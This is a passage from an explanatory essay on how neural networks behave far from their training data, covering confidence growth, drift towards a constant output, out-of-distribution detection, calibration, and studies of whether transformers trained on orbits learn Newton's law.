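Pixel values have a maximum, so most of these enlarged images are not valid images, and the theorem does not directly apply to photographs. But when the researchers cut the enlarged values back to the permitted range, the CIFAR-10 network still classified 99.9% of the resulting images with more than 95% confidence.

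Some classifiers become less confident far from their training data. A radial basis function network computes its scores from the distances between the input and stored examples, and each example's contribution fades to zero as the distance grows. Far from all the examples, every score is close to zero, so softmax divides the probability almost equally among the labels. The high confidence of ReLU networks far from their training data therefore comes from the ReLU design rather than from learning by example as such.

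### Drifting towards a constant

In experiments on more realistic images, by contrast, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that a network's outputs often drift towards a constant answer as the images become less like the training data (*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*). That answer tends to be close to the best output the network could give if it had to ignore its input.

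The best constant depends on the loss. Under cross-entropy, it is the frequency of each label in training. If half the training pictures show cats, 30% chickens and 20% dogs, the constant output is 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Under squared error, it is the average of the training answers.

Kang and colleagues tested the idea on eight datasets. They compared photographs of objects with sketches and paintings of them, skin images from one country with images from others, and reviews by one set of Amazon customers with reviews by another. They measured how unfamiliar each new dataset was by training a simple model to tell it apart from the training data. The easier the two were to tell apart, the closer the network's outputs generally came to the constant.

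Kang and colleagues traced this to the size of the signals inside the network. Training tunes each layer's weights to a limited set of patterns in the layer before. An unfamiliar picture matches those patterns less well, so the weighted sums are smaller, and they shrink further from layer to layer. Near the end of the network, the signal comes mostly from the biases, which do not depend on the input. When the researchers calculated the networks' output from the biases alone, it was close to the best constant.

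The pattern has exceptions. Adversarial changes to digits made the internal signals larger and moved the outputs away from the constant. Another network estimated people's ages from photographs of their faces. Blurring the photographs moved its outputs towards the constant, but adding speckles moved them away, towards higher ages. The researchers suggest that the network had learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. So a strange input can, by chance, contain a lot of what a network responds to.

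The best constant, which Kang and colleagues call maximally cautious, is cautious only in the sense that it gives the lowest average training loss possible without information about the input. In Zech and colleagues' study of chest X-rays, 1.2% of the images from one hospital were labelled as pneumonia. If a network trained only on those images drifted to the constant, it would give "no pneumonia" a probability of 98.8% for any sufficiently strange X-ray. Similarly, if the average distance to the car ahead was 40 metres in training, a regression model's prediction could drift towards 40 metres in thick fog, however close the car was.

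Engineers can sometimes choose a task so that the constant a network drifts towards on unfamiliar inputs leads to a sensible action. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for each possible answer, with 1 point for the right label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common labels, the average reward for naming any particular label is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, which is worse than the 0 for declining. A network whose predictions drift towards these averages will therefore decline, and theirs did so more often as the pictures became less familiar. An ordinary classifier trained on the same pictures almost never declined.

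### When each pattern applies

The theorem about growing confidence and the drift towards a constant are compatible because they concern different changes to the input. Hein and colleagues' theorem covers scaling up an input while keeping its proportions. Multiplying every pixel value by ten makes the weighted sums roughly ten times larger, so with enough scaling, even a picture that matches the weights poorly will eventually produce large scores. Kang and colleagues mostly kept pixel values in their normal range and changed the picture's content or style.

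Growing confidence is therefore more of a concern when inputs have no natural maximum, such as incomes or readings from a faulty sensor. Giving a sketch to a network trained on photographs is more likely to cause the drift than to increase the network's confidence.

But predictions often drift only part of the way toward the best constant. Hein and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 94.9% on ordinary test pictures and 80.0% on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of its ten categories. The best constant prediction would have given each label 10%. The network trained on digits drifted further, from 99.1% on digits to 65.4% on pictures of clothing and 46.3% on noise. Both networks were less confident about unfamiliar pictures, which fits Kang and colleagues' account, but still far more confident than they should have been.

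### Is every new photograph an extrapolation?

So far, it has been fairly obvious what counts as outside the data, such as 3 when the examples stop at 1. It is much less clear with thousands of inputs.

A prediction is commonly called interpolation if the new point lies inside the convex hull of the training points, and extrapolation if it lies outside. The convex hull is the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the points. For pins on a board, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue that by this definition, networks extrapolate on practically every new input.

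A simple calculation shows why a new picture is unlikely to fall inside the convex hull of the training set. Suppose the training set has 999 pictures. A new picture's value for any one pixel is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,000 values, so it has a 2 in 1,000 chance of being the highest or lowest, and a 0.998 chance of falling within the training range. If a picture has 2,500 pixels that vary independently, the chance that all of them fall within their ranges is 0.998 to the power of 2,500, or about 0.7%. Every picture inside the hull meets this condition, but many pictures that meet it are still outside. Real pixels are not independent, which improves the odds, but not nearly enough to make a new picture likely to fall inside the hull.

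Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem for points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. When d is large, a new point almost certainly lies outside the convex hull of the training points unless there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d of them. For 100 dimensions, that is about 11 trillion points.

Balestriero and colleagues tested whether new pictures fall inside the hull when described by a network's internal representation, which is more orderly than raw pixels. Their network represents each ImageNet picture as 512 numbers. When they used ten of those numbers, chosen at random, 90% of the test pictures were inside the hull of a million training pictures. With 20 numbers the share was 26%, and with 30 it was 1%. Because networks still classify pictures outside the hull accurately, the researchers conclude that being inside or outside it does little to predict how well a network will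 do.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already pointed out that generalizing from high-dimensional data requires extrapolation in this sense, and noted that the machine learning literature seemed to contain no definition of either term. Ruis (2021), who reproduced one of the figures in a blog post of the same title, concludes that people should stop using the two words this way when they discuss generalization.

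François Chollet, who created the Keras programming library, uses "interpolation" differently. In *Deep Learning with Python* he starts from the manifold hypothesis, the idea that natural data lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Most grids of pixels look like static, but the few that look like handwritten digits are connected, so one can gradually bend a 4 into a 9 through shapes that all look like digits. On this view, a network interpolates when it uses nearby digits on that surface to handle a new one. Averaging two digits pixel by pixel is a different operation and usually doesn't produce a digit.

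A circle shows how both sides can be right. Suppose 360 training points lie on it, one degree apart, and a new point is added halfway between two neighbours. The convex hull of the training points is a polygon with 360 corners, and the new point lies outside it by about 0.00004 of the radius. This is extrapolation by Balestriero and colleagues' definition, and collecting more points would never change that. Along the circle, though, the new point lies between two training points.

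Real pictures seem to be in a similar position. *Over-parameterization* (2022) reports that test pictures lie outside the hull even in a 64-dimensional space of features, but only to a limited extent. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, compressed the activity of networks' last internal layer into a few dimensions and found most test samples inside the hull there. Freeborn thinks both accounts are probably right, and that networks are likely to extrapolate poorly beyond the surface their data lie on.

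Chollet tells his readers never to expect more from a deep learning model than "crude interpolation" between its training examples. This is good advice for an engineer who has no particular reason to think that the pattern in the training data continues beyond it. But it is too strong as a general claim, because Xu and colleagues' networks learned linear functions that held far outside their training data by any definition.

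### Could any learner do better?

The training examples all lay between 0 and 1 and are consistent with any output at 3, so an output of 4 instead of 9 doesn't show that the network failed to learn from them.

The philosopher David Hume made the general point in the eighteenth century. Even if bread has always nourished us, it does not logically follow that the next loaf will. We could argue that the future will resemble the past because nature is uniform, but our only evidence for that is that nature has been uniform so far. Relying on that evidence already assumes that the future will resemble the past. Hume thought that we make such inferences out of habit, and that no noncircular argument can justify the habit.

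Nelson Goodman raised a further difficulty in 1955. Even if the future resembles the past, we need to know in which respects it does. He illustrated this with an invented word, "grue". In one version, a thing is grue if someone examines it before 2050 and it is green, or if nobody examines it before 2050 and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue. The same evidence therefore supports the prediction that emeralds first examined after 2050 will be green and the prediction that they will be blue.

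Goodman argued that "grue" seems artificial, with a date hidden in its definition, only because we start with the words "green" and "blue". The word "bleen" means the reverse, blue if examined before 2050 and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green".

Marcus's test is an example of this, because which pattern counts as simple depends on how the inputs are written. Every even example supports f(x) = x and the function that returns x for even numbers and x − 1 for odd ones equally well. The second function sounds as contrived as "grue", but for a network that receives binary digits, it amounts to copying every digit except the last, which is no more complicated than copying them all.

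In 1996 the computer scientist David Wolpert formalized this kind of doubt in what is now called a no-free-lunch theorem. Suppose there are only four pictures, A, B, C and D. Two learners are told that A and B are both labelled "cat", and must label C and D. One continues the pattern and labels both "cat", while the other reverses it and labels both "dog". The table lists every possible combination of correct labels for C and D, with the number each learner gets right.

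| True labels of C and D | Learner that continues the pattern | Learner that reverses it |
|---|---|---|
| Cat, cat | 2 | 0 |
| Cat, dog | 1 | 1 |
| Dog, cat | 1 | 1 |
| Dog, dog | 0 | 2 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

Any other learner would also average 1, including one that tossed a coin. Wolpert proved more generally that no learner is better on average than any other if all possible labellings count equally and we score only the inputs outside the training set. Rohlfs (2022), in *Generalization in neural networks*, notes that theoretical worst-case guarantees for new distributions are mostly uninformative in practice.

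The usual response is that not all labellings should count equally. With two possible labels, 1,000 pictures can be labelled in 2^1000 ways. Fewer than 2^980 descriptions are shorter than 980 bits, so fewer than one labelling in a million can be shortened by more than 20 bits. Averaging over all labellings is therefore almost the same as averaging over pure noise, where there is nothing to learn. The labels people give to photographs of cats and dogs are very different from noise. If the world contains many patterns with short descriptions, a learner that prefers them will do better than one that prefers patterns with long descriptions.

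This is a good reason to expect learning to work at all, but a much weaker guide to a particular case. In Wilson's example of inductive bias, a learner can use high powers of x but is penalized for each. Given the squares of numbers between 0 and 1, and a very mild penalty, it would find something close to x² and output nearly 9 at x = 3, where the ReLU network outputs 4. Suppose instead that the data record how far an object has fallen through air. At first the distance grows almost with the square of the time. Later, air resistance balances gravity, the object falls at a constant speed, and the graph becomes a straight line. Here the ReLU network's straight-line continuation would have the right shape, and the formula's would not. Both continuations are simple, and measurements from the first moments of the fall might not show which is right.

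Models can do better when given knowledge about the function they are learning. *Into the danger zone* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a model can extrapolate stably, with errors outside the data that shrink steadily as it gains terms. Requiring this stability makes the error inside the data shrink more slowly, but surprisingly, the slowdown is relatively smaller when there are many inputs. With one input, the error inside the data can shrink exponentially, for example by half with each added term. Requiring stable extrapolation reduces this to a power law, under which halving the error might take twice as many terms. With infinitely many inputs, the error inside the data already follows a power law, and it still does when stable extrapolation is required, though it may shrink more slowly. One of these results requires knowing in advance how strongly the function depends on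 each input.

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* showed with retrained networks that predictions far from the training data can depend on chance, even when the data and design are fixed.

### What a failure far from the data shows

If no learner can be right on every input, a wrong answer on an input far from its training data cannot by itself prove that a system understands nothing. Newton's mechanics gives badly wrong answers for objects moving close to the speed of light. That failure shows a limit of Newton's understanding, but he still understood how planets and cannonballs move.

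A failure outside the range where a network does well can still reveal what it has learned inside that range. Between 0 and 1, a network with many short pieces is almost indistinguishable from one that computes squares, but the two give different answers at 3. On a model-based account of understanding, this difference is important evidence because it shows that the first network does not represent the relationship between a number and its square. On an ability-based account, that network may still understand squares, but only between 0 and 1.

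A failure also counts more against a network if its training data contained the information needed to avoid it. Rohlfs gives the example of a lion standing on a city block, which people recognise at once but some popular classifiers mislabel. ImageNet contains many lions and many streets, so only the combination is new to a network trained on it. This failure is harder to excuse than the one at x = 3, because the street doesn't change how the lion looks. It suggests that the label depended partly on the savannah background. In Marcus's test, by contrast, the training data contained no information about what to do with a final 1.

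Successful extrapolation needs the same scrutiny. Xu and colleagues' two-layer network extrapolated a quadratic function because they had built squaring into every neuron. Someone who did not know this might credit the network with discovering the rule. A correct answer far from the training data is therefore stronger evidence of understanding when the model's design did not already favour that answer. Still, a built-in preference need not rule out understanding, since humans also start with preferences they didn't learn, and we don't usually count that against them.

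Despite Hume's problem, we can still fault a model for misplaced confidence. A physicist who has measured only the first second of a fall may not know what happens after a minute, but she can tell that a minute is far outside her measurements and decline to answer. The network that learned squares outputs 4 at x = 3 and 0.625 at x = 0.75, with nothing to mark the first as a guess. A classifier does output a confidence, but far from its training data that number can approach 1 just because the input is large.

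## Can a model recognise an input it knows nothing about?

Someone who understands what cats and dogs are can look at an aeroplane and say that it is neither. A classifier whose only labels are "cat" and "dog" can't give that answer, because softmax divides all the probability between the two. Low confidence or unusual internal activity might still show that something is wrong. Whether it does matters both to accounts that define understanding by abilities and to those that define it by representations. Recognising cats includes rejecting things that aren't cats, and a representation of cats is poor if an aeroplane can activate it as strongly as a cat can.

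A classifier may have low confidence because the input is ambiguous or because it belongs to none of the classes the classifier was trained on. If it gives "cat" and "dog" a probability of 0.5 each, the picture may show a small furry animal at dusk that could be either, or it may show a bicycle. A sharper photograph would show which animal it is, but it wouldn't help the classifier label the bicycle correctly. Detecting inputs like the bicycle is called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection.

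### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give the example of 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. To measure calibration, they group predictions by confidence and average the gap between each group's average confidence and its accuracy, weighted by group size. Suppose a classifier makes 1,000 predictions that fall into two groups. In the group of 600, the average confidence is 0.95 and 90% are right. In the group of 400, the average confidence is 0.70 and 60% are right. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

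Guo and colleagues found that a five-layer network with a 1990s design was well calibrated on tiny photographs from 100 categories. A 110-layer network was more accurate, but its confidence was much higher than its accuracy. A likely cause is that higher confidence continues to reduce the cross-entropy loss even after the network labels the training images correctly.

Engineers can often repair this with temperature scaling, which divides every score by the same number before the softmax step. Dividing scores of 2, 1 and 0 by 2 lowers the confidence in the top label from 0.67 to 0.51 without changing the label. But engineers choose the divisor using held-out examples from the training distribution, so it may not suit other inputs. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites earlier experiments in which accuracy and calibration got worse under distribution shift.

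Good calibration also doesn't show that a model can tell one input from another. If half the pictures show cats, a program that always answers "cat" with a confidence of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, even though its answer doesn't depend on the picture.

### A threshold on confidence

The simplest detector flags every input for which the classifier's confidence falls below a threshold. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) tested it on several kinds of data. AUC here is the probability that a random familiar input gets a higher confidence than a random unfamiliar one.

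| Training data | Unfamiliar inputs | AUC | Average confidence on the unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Photographs of scenes | 0.95 | 72% |
| Handwritten digits | Printed characters | 0.85 | 92% |
| Handwritten digits | Random noise | 0.90 | 91% |
| Words in newspaper articles | Words in weblogs | 0.61 | 93% |

The digit network was 91% confident about pure noise, so its confidence can't be taken at face value. The threshold still worked fairly well because the network was usually even more confident about real digits. The threshold worked badly for weblogs, whose language is close to that of newspapers.

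Later detectors seemed much better. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) describes a method that widens the gap in confidence between familiar and unfamiliar images. When the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar images, the method cut the share of unfamiliar images wrongly accepted from 34.7% to 4.3%.

Part of this progress may reflect easy tests. Researchers often took the familiar and unfamiliar pictures from different collections, which differ in style as well as subject. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2024) therefore uses 31,807 pictures from the same parent collection as ImageNet's usual 1,000 categories, but from 637 other categories. On these pictures, newer detectors hardly improved on the plain confidence threshold. They reacted more strongly to familiar objects in an unfamiliar style. When the researchers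 zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, the classifier was still 98% confident that it showed an ostrich, but the picture's ranking on two newer detectors fell by almost 40%.

### Distance and disagreement

Another method compares the network's representation of an input with its representations of the training examples, and flags the input if it is far from all of them. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it labelled with 95% accuracy. They then tried to use distance to detect pictures of dogs. The AUC was 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the representations of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of cats. Training hadn't rewarded the network for computing a feature that separates dogs from cats, and a distance measure can't detect a difference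 that is missing from the representations.

Even when the representation contains the difference between unfamiliar and familiar inputs, the rest of the representation can obscure it. Li and colleagues kept only the parts that best separated ImageNet from a particular unfamiliar collection, which improved detection by more than 10 percentage points on average. However, the best parts for one collection made detection worse for others, so an engineer would have to know which unfamiliar inputs to expect in order to choose them.

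Detection also depends on the random seed used in training, which is another case of underspecification. Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023), in *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, trained the same design on CIFAR-10 ten times with different seeds. Accuracy barely changed, but when they used distance to the nearest training examples to detect photographs of house numbers, the AUC differed by 50 percentage points between the best and worst seeds.

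A third method is to train several networks and check whether their predictions disagree. If two networks each give "cat" a probability of 0.5, both predictions indicate that the picture is ambiguous. If one gives 1 and the other gives 0, the average is also 0.5, but the uncertainty comes entirely from their disagreement, which suggests that the training data didn't determine the answer. The method fails when the networks all make the same mistake. For example, if they all tell cats from dogs by pointed ears, they could all classify an aeroplane as a cat because of its tail fin.

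Li and colleagues also object that disagreement shrinks as the training set grows, even though a model trained on more pictures of cats can still be shown an aeroplane. In their demonstration, which modelled uncertainty only in a network's last layer, detection got worse with more data. The objection is less decisive for whole networks, because more data from the same source doesn't necessarily remove the differences that D'Amour and colleagues found between retrained networks.

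### Density models

A density model learns, without labels, how probable each possible picture is under the training distribution. An engineer could use it to refuse to classify any picture that is too improbable, and many researchers expected this to work.

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained a deep generative model on CIFAR-10, which contains pictures of animals and vehicles, and then gave it photographs of house numbers. New CIFAR-10 pictures averaged 3.46 bits per pixel value and house numbers averaged 2.39, where fewer bits mean a more probable picture. Each picture has 3,072 values, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per picture. The model therefore gave a typical house number a probability about 2^3,300 times that of a typical new CIFAR-10 picture. A model trained on pictures of clothing also gave higher probabilities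 to handwritten digits. Averaging five separately trained models made almost no difference.

A biased coin shows how this can happen. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads. It is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails. Yet anyone who saw 100 heads would suspect a different coin, because there are vastly more sequences with about 60 heads. Images of house numbers are a little like the run of heads. Their pixel values have roughly the same average as those in CIFAR-10 but vary less, so they lie nearer the middle of the distribution, where the density is high. Nalisnick and colleagues could raise the probability of ordinary photographs just by making them greyer, and images of a single colour had the highest probability.

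Even a perfect density model would not be enough to judge whether a picture came from somewhere other than the training distribution. We would need to compare the picture's probability under that distribution with its probability under the alternative, and the training data contain no information about the alternative. Li and colleagues also point out that density depends on distinctions that may not matter. Suppose half of a collection shows 1,000 breeds of dog and the other half shows ten breeds of cat, with the breeds in each half equally common. A model of breeds would give each dog breed one-hundredth the probability of each cat breed, although the collection contains as many dogs as cats.

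### The wrong question?

Li and colleagues think these methods fail because neither measures whether an input came from a different source than the training data, which is what the engineer wants to know. The confidence threshold measures whether the classifier is unsure which label to choose, and the distance method measures whether the representation is unusual. A classifier trained on cats and dogs may confidently mislabel an aeroplane if the aeroplane has some feature that distinguishes cats from dogs, even if it barely resembles either.

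The mismatch causes errors in both directions. Li and colleagues trained a small network on cars and trucks, and it labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, and classifiers are often unsure which one to name. Those photographs are familiar, but confidence separated them from pictures of new categories with an AUC of only about 0.6.

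Larger models reduced the problem but did not remove it. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar pictures, a small standard network accepted 83% of the unfamiliar pictures in ImageNet-OOD. The largest model, first trained on a huge collection of images from the internet, accepted 56%. The average acceptance rate across 14 models and three unfamiliar collections was 66.5%. If 100 of every 10,000 pictures were unfamiliar, a detector with that average rate would catch about 34 of them and wrongly flag 495 familiar ones.

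Training a network on examples of unfamiliar things can make it worse at recognising unusual examples of familiar ones. Li and colleagues trained a network to be unsure about a set of outside pictures, which improved its detection of most other new categories, though not of handwritten digits. But its accuracy on altered or differently sourced pictures of the familiar categories fell by more than 10%.

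Another approach is to add an "other" label. In one test, a network learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as its examples of "other". It correctly put bottles and cans under "other", but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups.

The argument is a strong reason not to treat any of these methods as a guarantee, but a weaker reason not to use them. A smoke alarm also works indirectly, since it detects particles in the air and not fire, and it is useful because the two usually occur together. Low confidence and unfamiliarity occur together in some settings but not in others, and an engineer can't tell which kind of setting they have from the familiar data alone.

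### Can any method learn to do it?

Fang, Li and colleagues asked when detection is possible in principle in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022). Roughly, they call it learnable if some method, trained only on familiar examples, gets as close as we like to the best possible performance given enough of them. The same method must work for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data in some specified range.

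Detection is not learnable if that range is unrestricted. One obstacle is that the same picture might come from either source. Fang and colleagues proved that even without such overlap, standard networks can learn detection only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Any set of examples leaves gaps, which might contain unfamiliar inputs or familiar ones that haven't come up yet. The number of possible digital pictures is finite, so the theorem technically allows detection. However, a method that relied on this alone might have to store nearly every familiar picture, which would make it as impractical as Block's table of conversations.

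A detector can learn to reject unfamiliar inputs if they are always separated from familiar ones by a minimum distance. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) analyses a method for the case where every unfamiliar input is more than one unit away from every familiar one. The detector accepts anything within one unit of a training example and rejects the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it wrongly rejects fewer familiar ones as the number of training examples grows.

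The guarantee holds only if the gap exists. The network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks had no gap between dogs and cats in its representation, although the two animals differ in many ways. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere, much as Wolpert's theorem rules out a learner that is best at everything.

### Rangoli and microscope images

*Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?* (Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee, September 2026) tested two ImageNet networks on 100 pictures of rangoli, a South Asian decorative art made of geometric and floral patterns, and 100 microscope images. The networks had no label for either category, and they scattered the pictures over many unrelated labels. The most common label covered 22% of the rangoli pictures for one network and 14% for the other. For microscope images, the figures were 15% and 12%. The five most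 common labels together covered 37–63% of the pictures, compared with 89–99% for cats, dogs and cars.

The contrast arises partly because the researchers merged breeds of cat and dog and types of car into broad groups when counting. Scattered answers are also not in themselves a mistake when no label is right. People who had to choose among the same 1,000 labels might scatter their answers too, although many would first object that none of the labels fit.

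The networks' internal activity was more telling. Ponde and colleagues averaged this activity over 100 pictures of each category and measured how far the activity for each picture departed from that average. The departures were much larger for rangoli and microscope images than for cats, dogs and cars. The networks evidently had no stable pattern for "rangoli", even though a person who had never heard the word could see that the pictures belong together. The researchers call their findings indicative because they used small samples and few networks. The scatter is also visible only across a batch of pictures, so a single mislabelled rangoli looks like any other error.

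### Declining to answer

One response is to let the model abstain. Under Kang and colleagues' scoring, with 1 point for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining, a model that is right with probability p scores p − 4(1 − p) on average by answering, which is positive only when p is above 0.8. A calibrated classifier should therefore decline whenever its confidence is below 0.8. This rule works well for the animal at dusk, but it doesn't catch a dog that the classifier labels "truck" with a confidence of 0.99.

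A more promising reply is that a closed list of labels is an artificial limit. A vision-language model, trained on images together with text, can compare a picture with any phrase, so a user can add "aeroplane" or "rangoli" to the list without retraining it. Li and colleagues report evidence that broader knowledge helps. Their models that trained on about 21,000 ImageNet categories before specialising in the usual 1,000 were much better at detecting pictures from outside the 1,000, with almost no change in accuracy on the familiar ones.

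But the 21,000 categories included the supposedly new ones, so those pictures were no longer unfamiliar. Breadth helped less in the case of the vision-language model CLIP, a large version of which still accepted 69% of the ImageNet-OOD pictures at the usual threshold when judged on the 1,000 labels. Letting a model answer in its own words doesn't guarantee that it will decline when it should, since some vision-language models will describe a picture that nobody has supplied. A model with a wider vocabulary meets fewer things it has no word for, but it may still fail to detect them when it does.

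The same is true of people, which makes the opening comparison a little unfair. An adult who says that an aeroplane is neither a cat nor a dog has seen thousands of other kinds of thing, including aeroplanes. People are less reliable near the edge of what they know. Yang and colleagues had to leave violas out of their collection because human labellers can hardly tell them from violins unless the two are side by side. People who confuse the two can still easily tell that neither is a truck. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found that people lowered their ratings of how well they understood everyday devices, such as zips and flush toilets, after trying to explain how they work.

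## Does accurate prediction mean the model has learned how the data arise?

People can use a zip for years without being able to explain how it works. Similarly, Kepler could use ellipses to predict where Mars would be without knowing the law of force from which Newton later derived them. That law also applies to tides and cannonballs, which Kepler's ellipses don't cover.

A network that predicts planetary positions accurately might have learned something like Newton's law, or only something that gives the right positions. Orbits make a good test case because we know how the data arise.

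### Accurate orbits, nonsensical forces

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated orbits from ten million solar systems. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, predicts the next item in a sequence from the earlier ones. The researchers divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, and the network predicted a position by choosing an interval for each coordinate. In solar systems outside its training data, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means a perfect match.

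They then fine-tuned the network to output the force on each planet. Fine-tuning means training a network further on a new task, usually with far fewer examples. By Newton's law, the size of the force is F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. If the network already represented masses and distances, a few examples should have been enough for it to learn this formula. The researchers gave it 1% of the true forces in our solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor.

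Next, they fine-tuned the network to predict the size of the force, using 10,000 solar systems. For each of five new samples of solar systems, they used a program to search for a formula that fit the network's predictions. The program found five different formulas. None resembled Newton's law, and three did not include the distance. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)). The same program recovered Newton's law from the predictions of a model that had received the true masses, positions and velocities, so the search program did not cause the failure.

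Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The five formulas are good evidence that the network's force predictions did not come from Newton's law. But they are weak evidence that the network contained five other laws, because the program returns some formula even for predictions that follow no law.

### Same state, same prediction

Force is only one quantity that depends on how planets move. Vafa and colleagues designed a more general test, called an inductive bias probe. Every learner favours some patterns over others. One that has learned how a situation works should favour patterns that depend only on the situation's state, meaning the facts that determine what can happen next. For an orbit, these facts are the masses, relative positions and velocities.

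One of their simpler tests uses a marker that moves along a line of five squares, starting on square 1. If R is a step right and L is a step left, the sequences R and RRL both end on square 2, while RR and RRRL both end on square 3. The researchers give each square a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tune the network on a few labelled sequences, and record its predictions for others. They repeat this with new random labels. The table shows what two imaginary networks might predict for R, RRL, RR and RRRL, in that order.

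| Labels of squares 2 and 3 | Network that tracks the square | Network that uses only the last step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

Two sequences that end on the same square should always get the same prediction. They do 100% of the time with the network that tracks the square and 50% of the time with the other network. Sequences that end on different squares should often get different predictions. They do 50% of the time with the first network, which is the best possible result because the random labels of two squares match half the time, and 25% of the time with the second. The probe needs both measurements because a network that always predicted 0 would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

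Vafa and colleagues score models on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A transformer trained on sequences of steps never produced an illegal step on the five-square line, but it scored only 0.48 for giving the same state the same prediction and 0.68 for telling different states apart. The orbit network also did badly on a version of the probe for continuous states, often making similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

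### Kepler or Newton?

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to how the orbit network received its data. The 7,000 bins spanned 100 times the distance from the Earth to the sun, so the Earth's orbit was only about 140 bins wide. Training began with a random list of 768 numbers for each bin, so neighbouring bins initially had no more in common than distant ones. The network had to learn from the data which bins were close together.

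The network learned the bins' positions only roughly. Liu and colleagues found that the weighted sum of the 768 numbers that best matched a bin's true position had an R² of about 0.86. When a circular orbit was plotted using these estimated positions, it broke up into four blurred clouds. Such a poor map of space makes it hard to compute distances, let alone a force that depends on them. In experiments on a simpler problem, doubling the number of bins required about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good.

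Vafa and colleagues had tried the obvious remedy, which is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers and train it as a regression model, but it worked less well than bins. Liu and colleagues found that regression failed on long predictions, where each predicted position becomes an input for the next. Small errors grew until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off into space. They fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to predict from slightly wrong inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, regression did better than bins at every training set size they tried.

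The improved network still had not learned Newton's law. It used up to 100 past positions, and its internal activity encoded the dimensions of each ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) but the force much less accurately (about 0.9). In effect, it fitted an ellipse to the past positions and continued the curve, as Kepler might have done.

The researchers then let the network use only the last two positions. For short time steps, Newton's laws give approximately

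next position = current position + (current position − previous position) + acceleration × (time step)².

For example, if a planet moves from 10 to 12 along one axis in one unit of time, it would reach 14 after the next unit if nothing pulled on it. With an acceleration of −0.5, it reaches 13.5. The two positions provide everything needed for this prediction except the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. Computing something equivalent to the force would therefore greatly help a network restricted to two positions. This network encoded the force with an R² of about 0.999, compared with only about 0.9 for the ellipse.

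The network that fitted ellipses predicted more accurately, because using many positions made it less sensitive to noise. So anyone who chose between the two networks by accuracy would have picked the one that had not learned the law.

This undermines the strongest sceptical conclusion, that transformers can't learn the law behind the orbits, but supports the more modest claim that accurate predictions don't show that a network has learned it. Liu and colleagues also gave their network considerable help. By limiting it to two positions, they built in an important part of Newton's mechanics, the assumption that a planet's earlier history doesn't matter. In their simulations, the sun's pull at a given distance was the same for every orbit, so the network never had to learn how the force depends on the sun's mass. Finding the force in a network's activity is also an easier test than the one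 Vafa and colleagues set, in which the network had to use what it had learned on a new task.

Liu and colleagues speculate that a network with the force law would cope better with situations unlike its training data. If an asteroid strike changed a planet's course, that network should need only two positions from after the strike to predict the new orbit, while the other network would still be fitting its ellipse to many positions from the old one.

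Freeborn ran a similar comparison on Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars. One system learned to go straight from the date to the direction of Mars in the sky. It reproduced the recorded positions but contained no orbit. Freeborn gave the other system an ellipse, and it learned the ellipse's shape, size and timing. It arrived at an orbital period of 687.05 days (the modern figure is about 687) and an eccentricity, which measures how far an ellipse departs from a circle, of 0.096 (the modern figure is about 0.093).

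### From memorising to a rule

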